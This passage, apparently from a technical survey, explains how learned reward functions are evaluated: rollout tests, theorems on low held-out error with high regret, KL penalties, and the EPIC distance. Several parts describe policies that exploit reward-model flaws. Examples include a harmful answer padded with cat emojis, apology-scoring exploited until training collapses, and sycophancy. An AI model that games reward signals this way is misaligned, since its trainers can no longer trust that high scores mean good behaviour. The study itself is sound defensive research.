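McKinney and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the reward model's training data. A sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so nearly all the segments compared show good running. The reward model then learns little about how to rank the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

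Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, in which the true reward favours staying in the inside half. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training the relearner by trial and error, so a failed optimiser cannot explain a bad result. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

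This is probably because the sampler seldom left the inside half, so the data barely constrained the reward outside it. A single network sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident, and an optimal policy goes where the learned reward is high. Averaging networks lowers these peaks. Averaging hardly changed the samplers' scores, so those scores could not have shown which design was better.

It is unclear how far these results generalise. The tasks are simple, and training the sampler for longer did not have the same effect in a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells. Relearners' performance did not drop there, although the learned rewards moved further from the true one by EPIC distance once the sampler had trained for more than 400,000 steps. Either the increase in distance reflects a flaw that did not matter in that grid, or the policy test missed a flaw that would matter elsewhere.

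Sapora and colleagues give a reason to expect relearning failures in IRL. Older algorithms trained a policy to completion each time they changed the reward. Newer ones save computation by training the policy only a little between changes, so nothing ensures that a new policy can learn from the final reward. In the Ant task, new policies trained on such a reward ended with negative returns, and in three other tasks they stopped improving well short of the expert's performance. Retraining improved when the researchers kept data from all earlier policies, averaged several reward networks and occasionally restarted the policy.

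Training one new policy may not be enough to expose a fault in a learned reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment with a frozen reward model in which only one seed showed severe exploitation. In that seed, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, yet the average over seeds barely changed.

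### Measures in human-robot interaction

Robot researchers often use a planner, which computes the best trajectory for a given reward, in place of a trained policy. Tests then require less computation, but generalising from them is still a problem. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review how the field scores learned rewards. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as path length and jerkiness, and that the algorithm must learn a user's weights.

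Most measures are either parameter-based or reward-based. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the user's, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, which researchers call alignment. Reward-based measures are rollout tests that use a planner to compute the best trajectory for the learned weights, then calculate how much reward it earns under the user's weights.

In one example, the user weights path length and jerkiness equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). Both have an alignment of 0.98, so alignment can't be used to choose between them. On one navigation task, A has a regret of 0.08 and B has a regret of 0.52. When the goal moves, A's regret is 0.17 and B's is 0. A reward-based test on either task therefore favors the estimate that does worse on the other task.

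Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both failures can be arbitrarily bad. If the alignment is even slightly below 1, the loss in true reward has no upper limit. With estimate A, for example, suppose the robot can either stay put, with both features at 0, or take a route with features −10k and 8k. The learned weights value the route at 0.8k, so the robot takes it, but the user values it at −k. The loss grows with k although the weights stay the same. They also prove that near-optimal reward on a training task guarantees nothing about a test task, where the share of the best possible reward can be as low as zero.

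Worst cases may be rare, so the paper also reports simulations on three robot tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation for each comparison, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Alignment and true reward | True reward in training and test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.50 (−0.36 to 0.97) | 0.45 (−0.55 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 0.56 (−0.17 to 0.97) | 0.76 (−0.07 to 0.95) |
| Serving drinks | 0.42 (−0.06 to 0.85) | 0.80 (−0.17 to 1.00) |

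Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither class of measures is reliable. This seems a little harsh on reward-based measures, which carried over fairly well in two of the three tasks, though the ranges show that a tester could be unlucky. The estimates were also random weights rather than the output of a learning algorithm, so the correlations for real algorithms could be higher or lower.

### The price of closing the gaps

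Each of these gaps has a remedy, but most remedies multiply the number of training runs. The comparison of four algorithms in the previous section took 600 runs. Repeating every run with a second optimiser, to catch false negatives, makes 1,200. Adding three altered versions of each environment, to catch false positives, makes 4,800. If a reward has a loophole that policies exploit in only one training run in ten, a tester needs 29 policy seeds instead of five for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That brings the total to 27,840 runs, or about 400,000 GPU-hours at the rate Wang and colleagues reported for small language-model runs. The result still covers only the environments tested. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test tasks adversarially, which should find faults faster than choosing them at random, but the tester still has to define the set of tasks to search.

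Testers can find some faults before training, using fewer executions than a training run needs. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, label each outcome and check whether the reward scores a given kind of failure above the executions it competes with. If it does, they predict that training will make that failure more common. The check took between 120 and 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Their predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them only after training. The check works only for failures that someone has thought to label, so a tester who had never considered the wrong drawer would not have found it this way either.

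## Why a low test error does not guarantee a good policy

The evaluation that takes the least compute is to hold out part of the data when fitting the reward, then measure how far the learned reward is from the correct values on that part. It needs no policy, and in the comparison of four algorithms it would take 120 passes over a test set, one for each learned reward in each environment, while the rollout method takes 600 training runs. People evaluate most other machine-learning models with held-out data, and theory supports the practice because, given enough samples, a model's error on that data is close to its error on new data from the same source.

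Training a policy on a learned reward changes the distribution of transitions, because the policy's choices determine which transitions occur. Training pushes those choices towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when this distribution shift lets a small error lead to a bad policy.

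### A small error and the worst possible policy

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 1,000 actions. The true reward is 1 for 999 of them and 0 for the other one. The learned reward is correct for the 999 but is 1.1 for the bad action. The data contain every action equally often.

Fluri and colleagues measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned reward R̂ and the true reward R, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards:

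error = E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / (max R − min R)

Here D is the data distribution, the probability of each state-action pair in the data. In the example the gap is 1, so the error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But the best policy under the learned reward always takes the bad action. It earns 0 where it could have earned 1, so its normalised regret is 1, the highest possible. Fluri and colleagues call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

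The bad action makes up only 0.1% of the data, but the policy always takes it. The average error on the policy's own behaviour is therefore 1.1, a thousand times the average of 0.0011 on the data. Testing may not detect even this smaller error, because a random test set of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of missing the bad action, and the measured error is then exactly zero.

### Safe and unsafe data distributions

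Fluri and colleagues define when a mismatch can happen using ε, the largest error the tester will accept, and L, the level at which regret becomes unacceptable. A data distribution is safe if, for every learned reward with an error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that reward has regret below L. It is unsafe if even one such reward has an optimal policy with regret of L or more, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce that reward.

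The positive theorem covers any data distribution that gives every state-action pair a positive probability. For any such distribution and any L above zero, the distribution is safe if ε is small enough.

The proof relies on the fact that a small average error leaves little room for a large error on any one pair. If a pair has probability p in the data, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p on that pair, measured in units of the reward gap. The learned reward is therefore within ε/p_min of the true one everywhere, where p_min is the probability of the rarest pair. The next step, which *PoEM* (2026) uses for language models, is that if two rewards differ by at most δ everywhere, any policy's values under them also differ by at most δ. With discounted rewards over many steps, this bound becomes δ/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best under the learned reward can then fall short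 of the truly best one by at most twice the bound, because the learned reward may overrate the first and underrate the second.

This argument gives a bound with a 2 in the denominator. Fluri and colleagues obtain √2 instead, so that D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p_min × L.

They also prove that no bound can improve on this one by more than a further factor of √2. In the example, with L = 1, the bound guarantees safety for errors below 0.0007. The exact threshold is 0.001, because a learned reward has to raise the bad action's reward by 1 before that action looks as good as the others. The example's error of 0.0011 is just above this threshold.

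By the negative theorem, a data distribution is unsafe for a given ε if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. The proof uses a learned reward that equals the true reward except on the pairs this policy visits, where it equals the highest true reward found anywhere. The bad policy then earns the maximum learned reward at every step, so no other policy beats it. Errors are scaled so that the full reward gap counts as 1, which means the error on each altered pair is at most 1. Since the altered pairs make up less than ε of the data, the average error is below ε.

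The two theorems are compatible because how small the error ε must be depends on the data distribution D. Some ε is small enough for each D that covers everything, but no single ε is small enough for all of them. With n equally frequent actions, one of them bad, the data are safe for errors below 1/n. A tester who accepts an error of 0.0005 is therefore protected with 1,000 actions but not with 3,000. In practice, testers settle on an acceptable error without knowing how thin the data's coverage gets, so the negative theorem, in which ε is chosen before D, describes their position better.

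Better data may not help either. Fluri and colleagues show that every distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies with unacceptable regret, no two of which share a state-action pair. Because these policies don't overlap, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less. With one good action and 1,000 bad ones, for example, no dataset makes an error of 0.001 safe. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri argues that chatbots may well be in this situation because a harmful answer can take so many forms. He gives the example of answering a dangerous request with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model's training data will contain almost no such answers, so the model can rate them highly and still have a low error.

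For training without a penalty, the paper also shows that a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. In the example with a single bad action, these require that the bad action's share of the data and the combined share of the good actions each exceed ε. A dataset in which half the samples show the bad action would therefore tolerate errors of almost 0.5, about 500 times as much as the uniform data. But building that dataset requires already knowing which action is bad. This problem is general, because the inequalities depend on the true reward and the transition probabilities. Fluri and colleagues could compute the inequalities only in toy environments.

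### Which experiments the theorem could spare

The positive theorem is strong enough to use in the two-state world from the first section, which has four state-action pairs, returns from 0 to 10, rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9. If the data cover the four pairs equally, the bound is ε < 0.177 × L, so an average error below 0.0177 guarantees a normalised regret below 0.1 for every policy that is optimal under the learned reward. A tester could accept any reward that meets this bound without training a policy on it. However, the theorem assumes perfect optimisation, so testing whether PPO can learn from the reward would still require training runs.

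The required error shrinks quickly as the environment grows. The rarest state-action pair makes up at most 1 divided by the number of pairs, and the product of the other factors before L in the bound is at most 1/√2. A grid of 20 by 20 cells with four actions has 1,600 pairs, so keeping regret below 0.1 takes an error below about 0.00004, even if the data covers all pairs equally. To confirm an error this low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 68,000 held-out samples with no mistakes, assuming that no individual error exceeds the reward gap.

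A language model has far more possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens. The error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁸, and no test set could confirm an error that small.

The theorem is therefore useful mainly where policy tests already take little compute. In an environment small enough for data to cover every pair well, a computer can usually work out the optimal policy for a learned reward directly, as McKinney and colleagues did in their grid. The theorem cannot replace the language-model runs that take hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours.

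The error measure also requires true reward values for the held-out pairs, but human annotators usually give only preferences. Fluri reports that a small average error guarantees that several other common measures are small too, including those that use choices between trajectories. A learned reward built to have a misleadingly small error on the original measure will therefore also do misleadingly well on these. The negative results thus carry over to the other measures, but the positive theorem does not automatically apply to them.

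### What a KL penalty changes

With the KL penalty used in RLHF, training maximises

E_π[R̂] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own responses. The best policy for this objective has a simple formula, which Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces through statistical physics, control theory and language modelling:

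π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(R̂(a)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve the formula for R̂ and substitute the result into the objective, the objective for any policy π becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for all policies, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is optimal.

In the example with 1,000 actions, let the reference policy choose uniformly, as in the data. Under the formula, the bad action gets the probability

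1 / (1 + 999 × exp(−0.1/β)),

where 0.1 is the amount by which the learned reward prefers it to the others.

| β | Probability of the bad action after training |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.0145 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.11% |

The probability of the bad action reaches one half when exp(0.1/β) = 999, which gives β = 0.1/ln 999 ≈ 0.0145. The same reward, with the same held-out error of 0.0011, is almost harmless at β = 0.1 and disastrous at β = 0.01. A tester who knows only the error cannot tell these cases apart. Even at β = 1, training makes the policy slightly worse than the reference policy, which takes the bad action 0.1% of the time. The other actions are all equally good, so there was nothing to gain from training on this reward.

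Fluri and colleagues prove that penalising rare actions during training only partly restores the guarantee. The data must again cover every state-action pair, and the reference policy must not already be optimal for the penalised true reward. Under these conditions, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, but this guarantees little if the reference policy is poor. A data distribution is still unsafe if some deterministic policy has the worst possible regret and the data cover that policy thinly enough. Coverage has to be thinner than without a penalty for this to happen, because the learned reward must overrate the policy by more to make up for the penalty.

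The example shows why the extra amount helps so little. Suppose β = 0.1 and the bad action has probability p under the reference policy, while every other action still has a true and learned reward of 1. The next table gives the learned reward at which the bad action's probability reaches one half, and the average error this causes.

| Reference probability p | Learned reward needed | Average error |
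|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1.69 | 0.0017 |
| 1 in a million | 2.38 | 0.0000024 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.07 | 0.0000000031 |

The penalty for choosing a rare action grows only logarithmically as the action becomes rarer, while the action's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. So the rarer a bad action is, the smaller the average error that is enough to cause a mismatch.

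The paper's theorem on RLHF applies the same idea to preference data. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability exp(R(a))/(exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))), and measures how well the learned reward predicts those choices. Data sampled from the reference policy are unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts, if every prompt has at least one response with a low true reward and a sufficiently low probability under that policy. In the original example, only 0.2% of random pairs compare the bad action with a good one. In those pairs, the true chance of preferring the bad action is 27% and the learned reward predicts 52%, but the discrepancy averaged over all pairs is only 0.0005.

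A stronger penalty can help. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and add a χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. For a policy that always takes the bad action, this ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. At a weight of 0.01, the KL penalty is 0.069, less than the 0.1 the policy gains in learned reward. A χ² penalty with the same weight would be many times that gain. Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough preference data, their method is never much worse than the reference policy.

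### Objections to the worst case

A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one learned reward could pass the test and still lead to a bad policy, even if no algorithm would ever learn that reward. This standard may be too pessimistic, because neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts, and Fluri expects the same of reward models. He replies that the paper treats the learning algorithm as a black box because he and his co-authors know of no other tractable assumption. How closely the results match practice remains open, and he calls them only weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. He also cites the RLHF theorem as a sign that the problem persists in a specific method. That theorem uses the actual loss and penalty of RLHF, but it is still based on the worst reward model, so it doesn't answer the objection about what networks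 tend to learn.

The effect of errors in the learned reward depends on how they are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus a random error. If the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward is no better than that policy's.

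Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores largely consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the reference model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average learned reward by less than 0.03. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be 1.3, far more than the gain. An error on one strange sequence is therefore much less dangerous than the worst case suggests, but an error that affects a whole style of answer is more concerning because the probabilities of all the answers in that style add up.

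Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the weaker of these assumptions. In the example with 1,000 actions, the only overrated action is also the only bad one. Real reward models can have errors of this kind too. Luo and colleagues found that, on the initial robot policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was one in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%. Most failures were easy to recognise, so the overall figure hid the error on wrong-drawer failures, which training went on to reinforce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

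The theorems also assume that training finds the optimal policy, but in practice training may never come across the flaw in the learned reward. A run that draws 102,400 responses, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, has about a 0.01% chance of drawing a response whose probability is one in a billion, if that probability stays fixed. Real training changes the probabilities, so a policy can reach a rare response through a series of more common ones that each score a little higher. How often this happens depends on the optimiser and can't be inferred from held-out error.

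These objections make the worst case less likely, but they don't make held-out error a reliable way to choose between rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reward models that reasoned before scoring did consistently better on validation tasks than models that only gave an answer. Their advantage shrank during policy training and often reversed. It is similarly difficult to predict the results of training from accuracy benchmarks for reward models.

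### Testing where the policy will go

A tester can get more from the same number of labels by accounting for the shift. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the regret of KL-penalised training by

coverage factor × variance of the error / (2β).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability in the test data, across all rewards on the straight line between the learned reward and the true one. Regret here is the unnormalised loss in the penalised objective.

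In the example, the variance of the error is 0.0012. At β = 0.1, the largest ratio is 2.7, for the bad action, and the bound is 0.016, compared with an actual regret of 0.0027. Held-out data give a useful guarantee here, and a team that accepted a loss of 0.016 could skip the policy test. At β = 0.01, the ratio is 957 and the bound is 58, which is useless when rewards differ by at most 1. In a real application, the tester doesn't know the true reward and so can't calculate the coverage factor exactly. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current one, although they admit that this usually can't be verified.

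Under that assumption, they derive a distribution, called the envelope, from which to sample outputs for labelling. It gives extra weight to outputs that some plausible reward would make common after training. They compare it with ordinary sampling in a simplified model with one good output and many rare bad ones. The current reward overrates every bad output, and correcting it requires a label for each. With 100 bad outputs that together have a probability of 0.1%, their theorem guarantees that about 1,500 labels from the envelope will cover all of them with 95% confidence. Even 71,000 labels from ordinary sampling will probably miss enough bad outputs for strong optimisation to exploit. In experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, correcting the reward with envelope samples also reduced reward hacking, while using samples from the original model did not.

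This bound uses the variance of the error instead of its average size, so it is unaffected by a constant added to the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives such a constant as an example of a harmless numerical error. Potential shaping is also harmless when an agent acts over many steps, but the errors it produces usually differ between transitions, so their variance is not zero and they still affect the bound.

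## Measuring the distance between two rewards: EPIC

Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions using a distance they call Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It converts both rewards to a standard form before comparing them, so that harmless differences such as potential shaping are ignored. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 whenever the two rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues believe EPIC was the first method to evaluate rewards quantitatively without training a policy.

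### The canonical form

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, and a tester who sees only the resulting numbers does not know Φ. EPIC cancels it by averaging the reward over many ways of leaving each state. The tester chooses one distribution over states and one over actions, and draws two states S and S′ and an action A from them independently. The canonical form of R is then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

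The formula takes the reward, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The last term is the same for every transition and removes any constant added to all rewards. The next table shows how shaping changes each of the four terms. In it, m is the average potential of a state.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
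| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | −γ²m + γm |

The right-hand column adds up to zero, so a reward and all its shaped versions have the same canonical form. The terms in m cancel only because S and S′ come from the same distribution.

In the two-state world, with states and actions drawn uniformly, the original reward R averages 0.5 for leaving either state. The canonical value for moving from x to y is therefore 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The shaped reward, with a potential of 0 at x and 10 at y, averages 5 for leaving x, −5 for leaving y and 0 overall. The canonical value for the same move is then 10 − 4.5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5, as before.

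| Transition | R | R shaped | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

These averages include transitions that never happen in the reliable world, such as "staying" in x and arriving in y. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, because a transition that is impossible in the test environment may become possible where people use the system.

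### Correlating what remains

The canonical form of 100R is still 100 times that of R. EPIC deals with scale by using the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line and does not change when someone multiplies either set by a positive constant or adds a constant to it. The Pearson distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Small distances require very high correlations. For example, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.98.

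The EPIC distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical forms, computed over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution that the tester chooses. The Pearson distance between R and its shaped version in the table above is 0.38 before canonicalisation and 0 after. The next table uses the four candidate rewards from the first section, with coverage uniform over all eight conceivable transitions.

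| Candidate | L2 distance from R | EPIC distance from R |
|---|---|---|
| 100R | 198 | 0 |
| R shaped | 19.1 | 0 |
| Slip reward | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| −0.001R | 2.0 | 1 |

EPIC reverses the order that numerical distance gave. The two equivalent rewards are now at distance zero, and the opposite reward is as far away as possible. The slip reward is at 0.82, farther than an unrelated reward, although it has the same best policy as R in the reliable world. In the version where "go" slips a fifth of the time, it ranks all policies exactly as R does. EPIC gives the same distance in both worlds because it does not use the transition probabilities. So a large EPIC distance does not prove that a reward will train bad policies in a particular environment.

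### What to compare a learned reward with

EPIC needs a second reward to compare against, which in a benchmark is the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances when a dataset contains true reward values.

When the true reward is expensive to query, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with a proxy instead. The tester makes one set of queries, large enough to fit a proxy within an EPIC distance ε of the true reward. Because EPIC is a pseudometric, it obeys the triangle inequality, so any learned reward is at most ε farther from the true reward than it is from the proxy. If the true reward is what a group of people want, however, nobody can query it directly to confirm ε.

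They also propose comparing learned rewards with one another. If several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right, and what a researcher learns by inspecting one partly applies to the others. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods learned from the same data, because they can share mistakes.

### Estimating the distance from samples

A computer can calculate EPIC exactly in a small environment. In larger ones, the algorithm estimates it from a batch of transitions drawn from the coverage distribution and a separate batch of actions paired with next states. For each transition (s, a, s′), it averages the reward over all the pairs twice, once as if the agent left s and once as if it left s′, and uses these averages to approximate the transition's canonical value. It skips the last term of the formula because that term is constant and cannot affect a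 correlation. The algorithm then does the same for the other reward and correlates the two lists of values.

The transitions usually come from recordings of some policy, and the separate batch of states and actions comes from the same recordings. EPIC makes so many reward queries because it averages over that whole batch for every transition.

Broad distributions make the canonical form more stable. If one transition's reward is wrong, the correction terms change in proportion to the probability of that transition's action times the probability of its next state. A single wrong reward can therefore distort the whole comparison if the distribution is concentrated on a few states.

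### From distance to regret

The main theorem limits how much true return is lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. For a finite set of states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. Regret is in the units of the true reward, without normalisation.

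K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. It must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy (the one for the true reward or the one for the learned reward) as it is in the coverage distribution. In the two-state world, the best policy eventually stays in y forever, so "stay in y" reaches a probability of 1. Uniform coverage of the eight conceivable transitions gives it a probability of 1/8, so K is 8. Covering only the four that can occur reduces K to 4. If the coverage distribution gave "stay in y" a probability of 1/1,000, K would be 1,000, and if it left that transition out, there would be no bound.

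The 16 in the bound is the product of 2, 2 and 4. The proof first scales both canonical forms to length 1, so the straight-line distance between them is 2D. Their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is at most 2D. At any time step, the average difference on an optimal policy's transitions is at most K times that, or 2KD. Summing these differences over discounted time steps shows that the policy's returns under the two scaled rewards differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).

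Regret combines two such disagreements, as in the bound from held-out error, so the bound becomes 4KD/(1 − γ). Finally, the proof converts this back to the units of the true reward R by multiplying by the length of R's canonical form. That length is at most 4‖R‖, because the canonical form has four terms and none is longer than R. This step assumes that the coverage distribution draws s, a and s′ independently, which is true of uniform coverage of all conceivable transitions but not of transitions recorded from a policy.

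The theorem applies to any environment with the same states, actions and discount, including untested ones, as long as K is large enough for the optimal policies there. Gleave and colleagues use two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, Path and Cliff, to illustrate this advantage over a rollout test. When moves are reliable, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. When the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4. A tester who trained policies only in the reliable grid could conclude that the rewards are equivalent, even though their EPIC distance is 0.27.

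Calculating K exactly requires the optimal policies, which the tester is trying to avoid computing. With uniform coverage, the number of states squared times the number of actions is a safe value for K, but it makes the already loose bound not very informative in a large environment. For continuous spaces, the paper assumes that rewards change gradually between neighbouring transitions and replaces K with a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

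The theorem gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give one for arbitrary environments. For example, if every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same, so regret is zero however wrong the reward is. Skalse and colleagues prove that no distance built like EPIC is sound by their stricter standard for an upper bound.

### Two simpler distances and why they fail

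Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare with, so they built two baselines. Episode return correlation (ERC) skips canonicalisation and takes the Pearson distance between two rewards' episode returns. This is a natural choice because an agent maximises returns, and researchers had already plotted the returns of learned and true rewards against each other.

ERC works if every episode starts in the same state, because shaping then lowers all returns by the same amount, but it fails when the starting state varies. Suppose an agent acts at random in the two-state world, starting in x or y with equal probability. The shaped reward lowers the return by 10 for episodes that start in y and leaves the others unchanged. The random rewards along the way cause much less variation than this shift, so the correlation between the original and shaped returns is only 0.22, and ERC gives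 the two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.62.

ERC distance can also be small for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. If someone shapes both R and −R with a potential of 100 at y, the starting state determines nearly all the variation in both returns, and the ERC distance between the shaped rewards is 0.02.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) handles shaping by searching every rescaled and shaped version of one reward for the version numerically closest to the other reward. It measures the distance between the two, then divides by the result of the same calculation for a reward that is zero everywhere, because the distance would otherwise depend on the other reward's scale. Allowing both rewards to vary would not work instead, because both could shrink towards zero, making every distance zero.

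NPEC is invariant by construction, but it isn't symmetric, so the distance from A to B can be twice the distance from B to A. The larger problem is that, outside small environments, the potential has to be represented by a neural network and fitted by gradient descent, which often stops short of the best answer. NPEC distances should never exceed 1, but in two simulated running tasks the estimates often did.

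Both baselines, NPEC and ERC, did badly in PointMass, a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin. One reward is given only near the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. The two are equivalent, and EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. ERC did better in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, where it gave lower distances between running and backflipping rewards when both favoured the same direction. EPIC put every pair of running and backflipping rewards about 0.71 apart, as it would for unrelated rewards.

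### Predicting returns in PointMaze

The main test of EPIC used the learned rewards from PointMaze: one from regression, one from preference comparisons and two from adversarial IRL (AIRL). One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other depends on both the state and the action. The researchers calculated each reward's distance from the true one in the training maze. They compared this distance with the average return of nine newly trained policies in that maze and of nine in an unseen maze with the wall in a different place.

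The experiments used three coverage distributions. One came from a policy that acts at random, one from an expert policy, and one from a mixture that follows one of these two policies and has a 5% chance of switching to the other at each step.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
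| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the one learned by regression and the one learned from preferences are close to the true reward and train good policies in both mazes. The two AIRL rewards are several times farther from the true reward, and policies trained on them fail in both mazes.

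The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards did well in the training maze, so they did not reveal this failure. Gleave and colleagues infer that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions those policies make but not on the transitions a new policy tries. Both rewards scored poorly on EPIC under all three coverage distributions, so a tester who trusted EPIC could have rejected them without the 36 training runs that revealed the failure.

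The distances are less useful for choosing between the two good rewards. The regression reward is closer to the true reward under every coverage distribution, but in the unseen maze the preference reward produced better policies, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The preference reward even produced better policies than the true reward, whose distance from itself is zero. EPIC measures agreement with the true reward but does not measure how easily an algorithm can learn from a reward. A tester choosing between close candidates would still need to train policies.

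The final rewards are a small sample, but the researchers also saved versions of each reward during training. The EPIC distance and the regret of these versions fell together as training went on, which is further evidence that EPIC can track a reward's progress.

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. The baselines were less stable. The NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as large under expert coverage.

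Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions. One, called Jail, confined the agent to a tiny square that did not contain the goal. Under Jail, the regression reward, one of the best, had a distance of 0.705, the same as an unrelated reward would get. Gleave and colleagues write that one of the four distributions changes EPIC's ranking, but their results show that two do. The distribution from a policy that goes to the wrong corner also reverses the order of the two AIRL rewards.

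### Mirage

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make these methods give wrong results. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the start, behind the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it and an expert has no reason to go there.

Under random coverage, Mirage has a distance of 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward. A tester who had only this column would choose Mirage over every learned reward, and the policies trained on it would do about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The estimate is also unstable, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.035, because it depends on how often the random policy reaches the mirage. Expert coverage almost never reaches it and gives a distance of 0.00005. Only the mixture reveals the fault, with a distance of 0.397, because the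 expert gets round the wall and the random policy then strays from the route.

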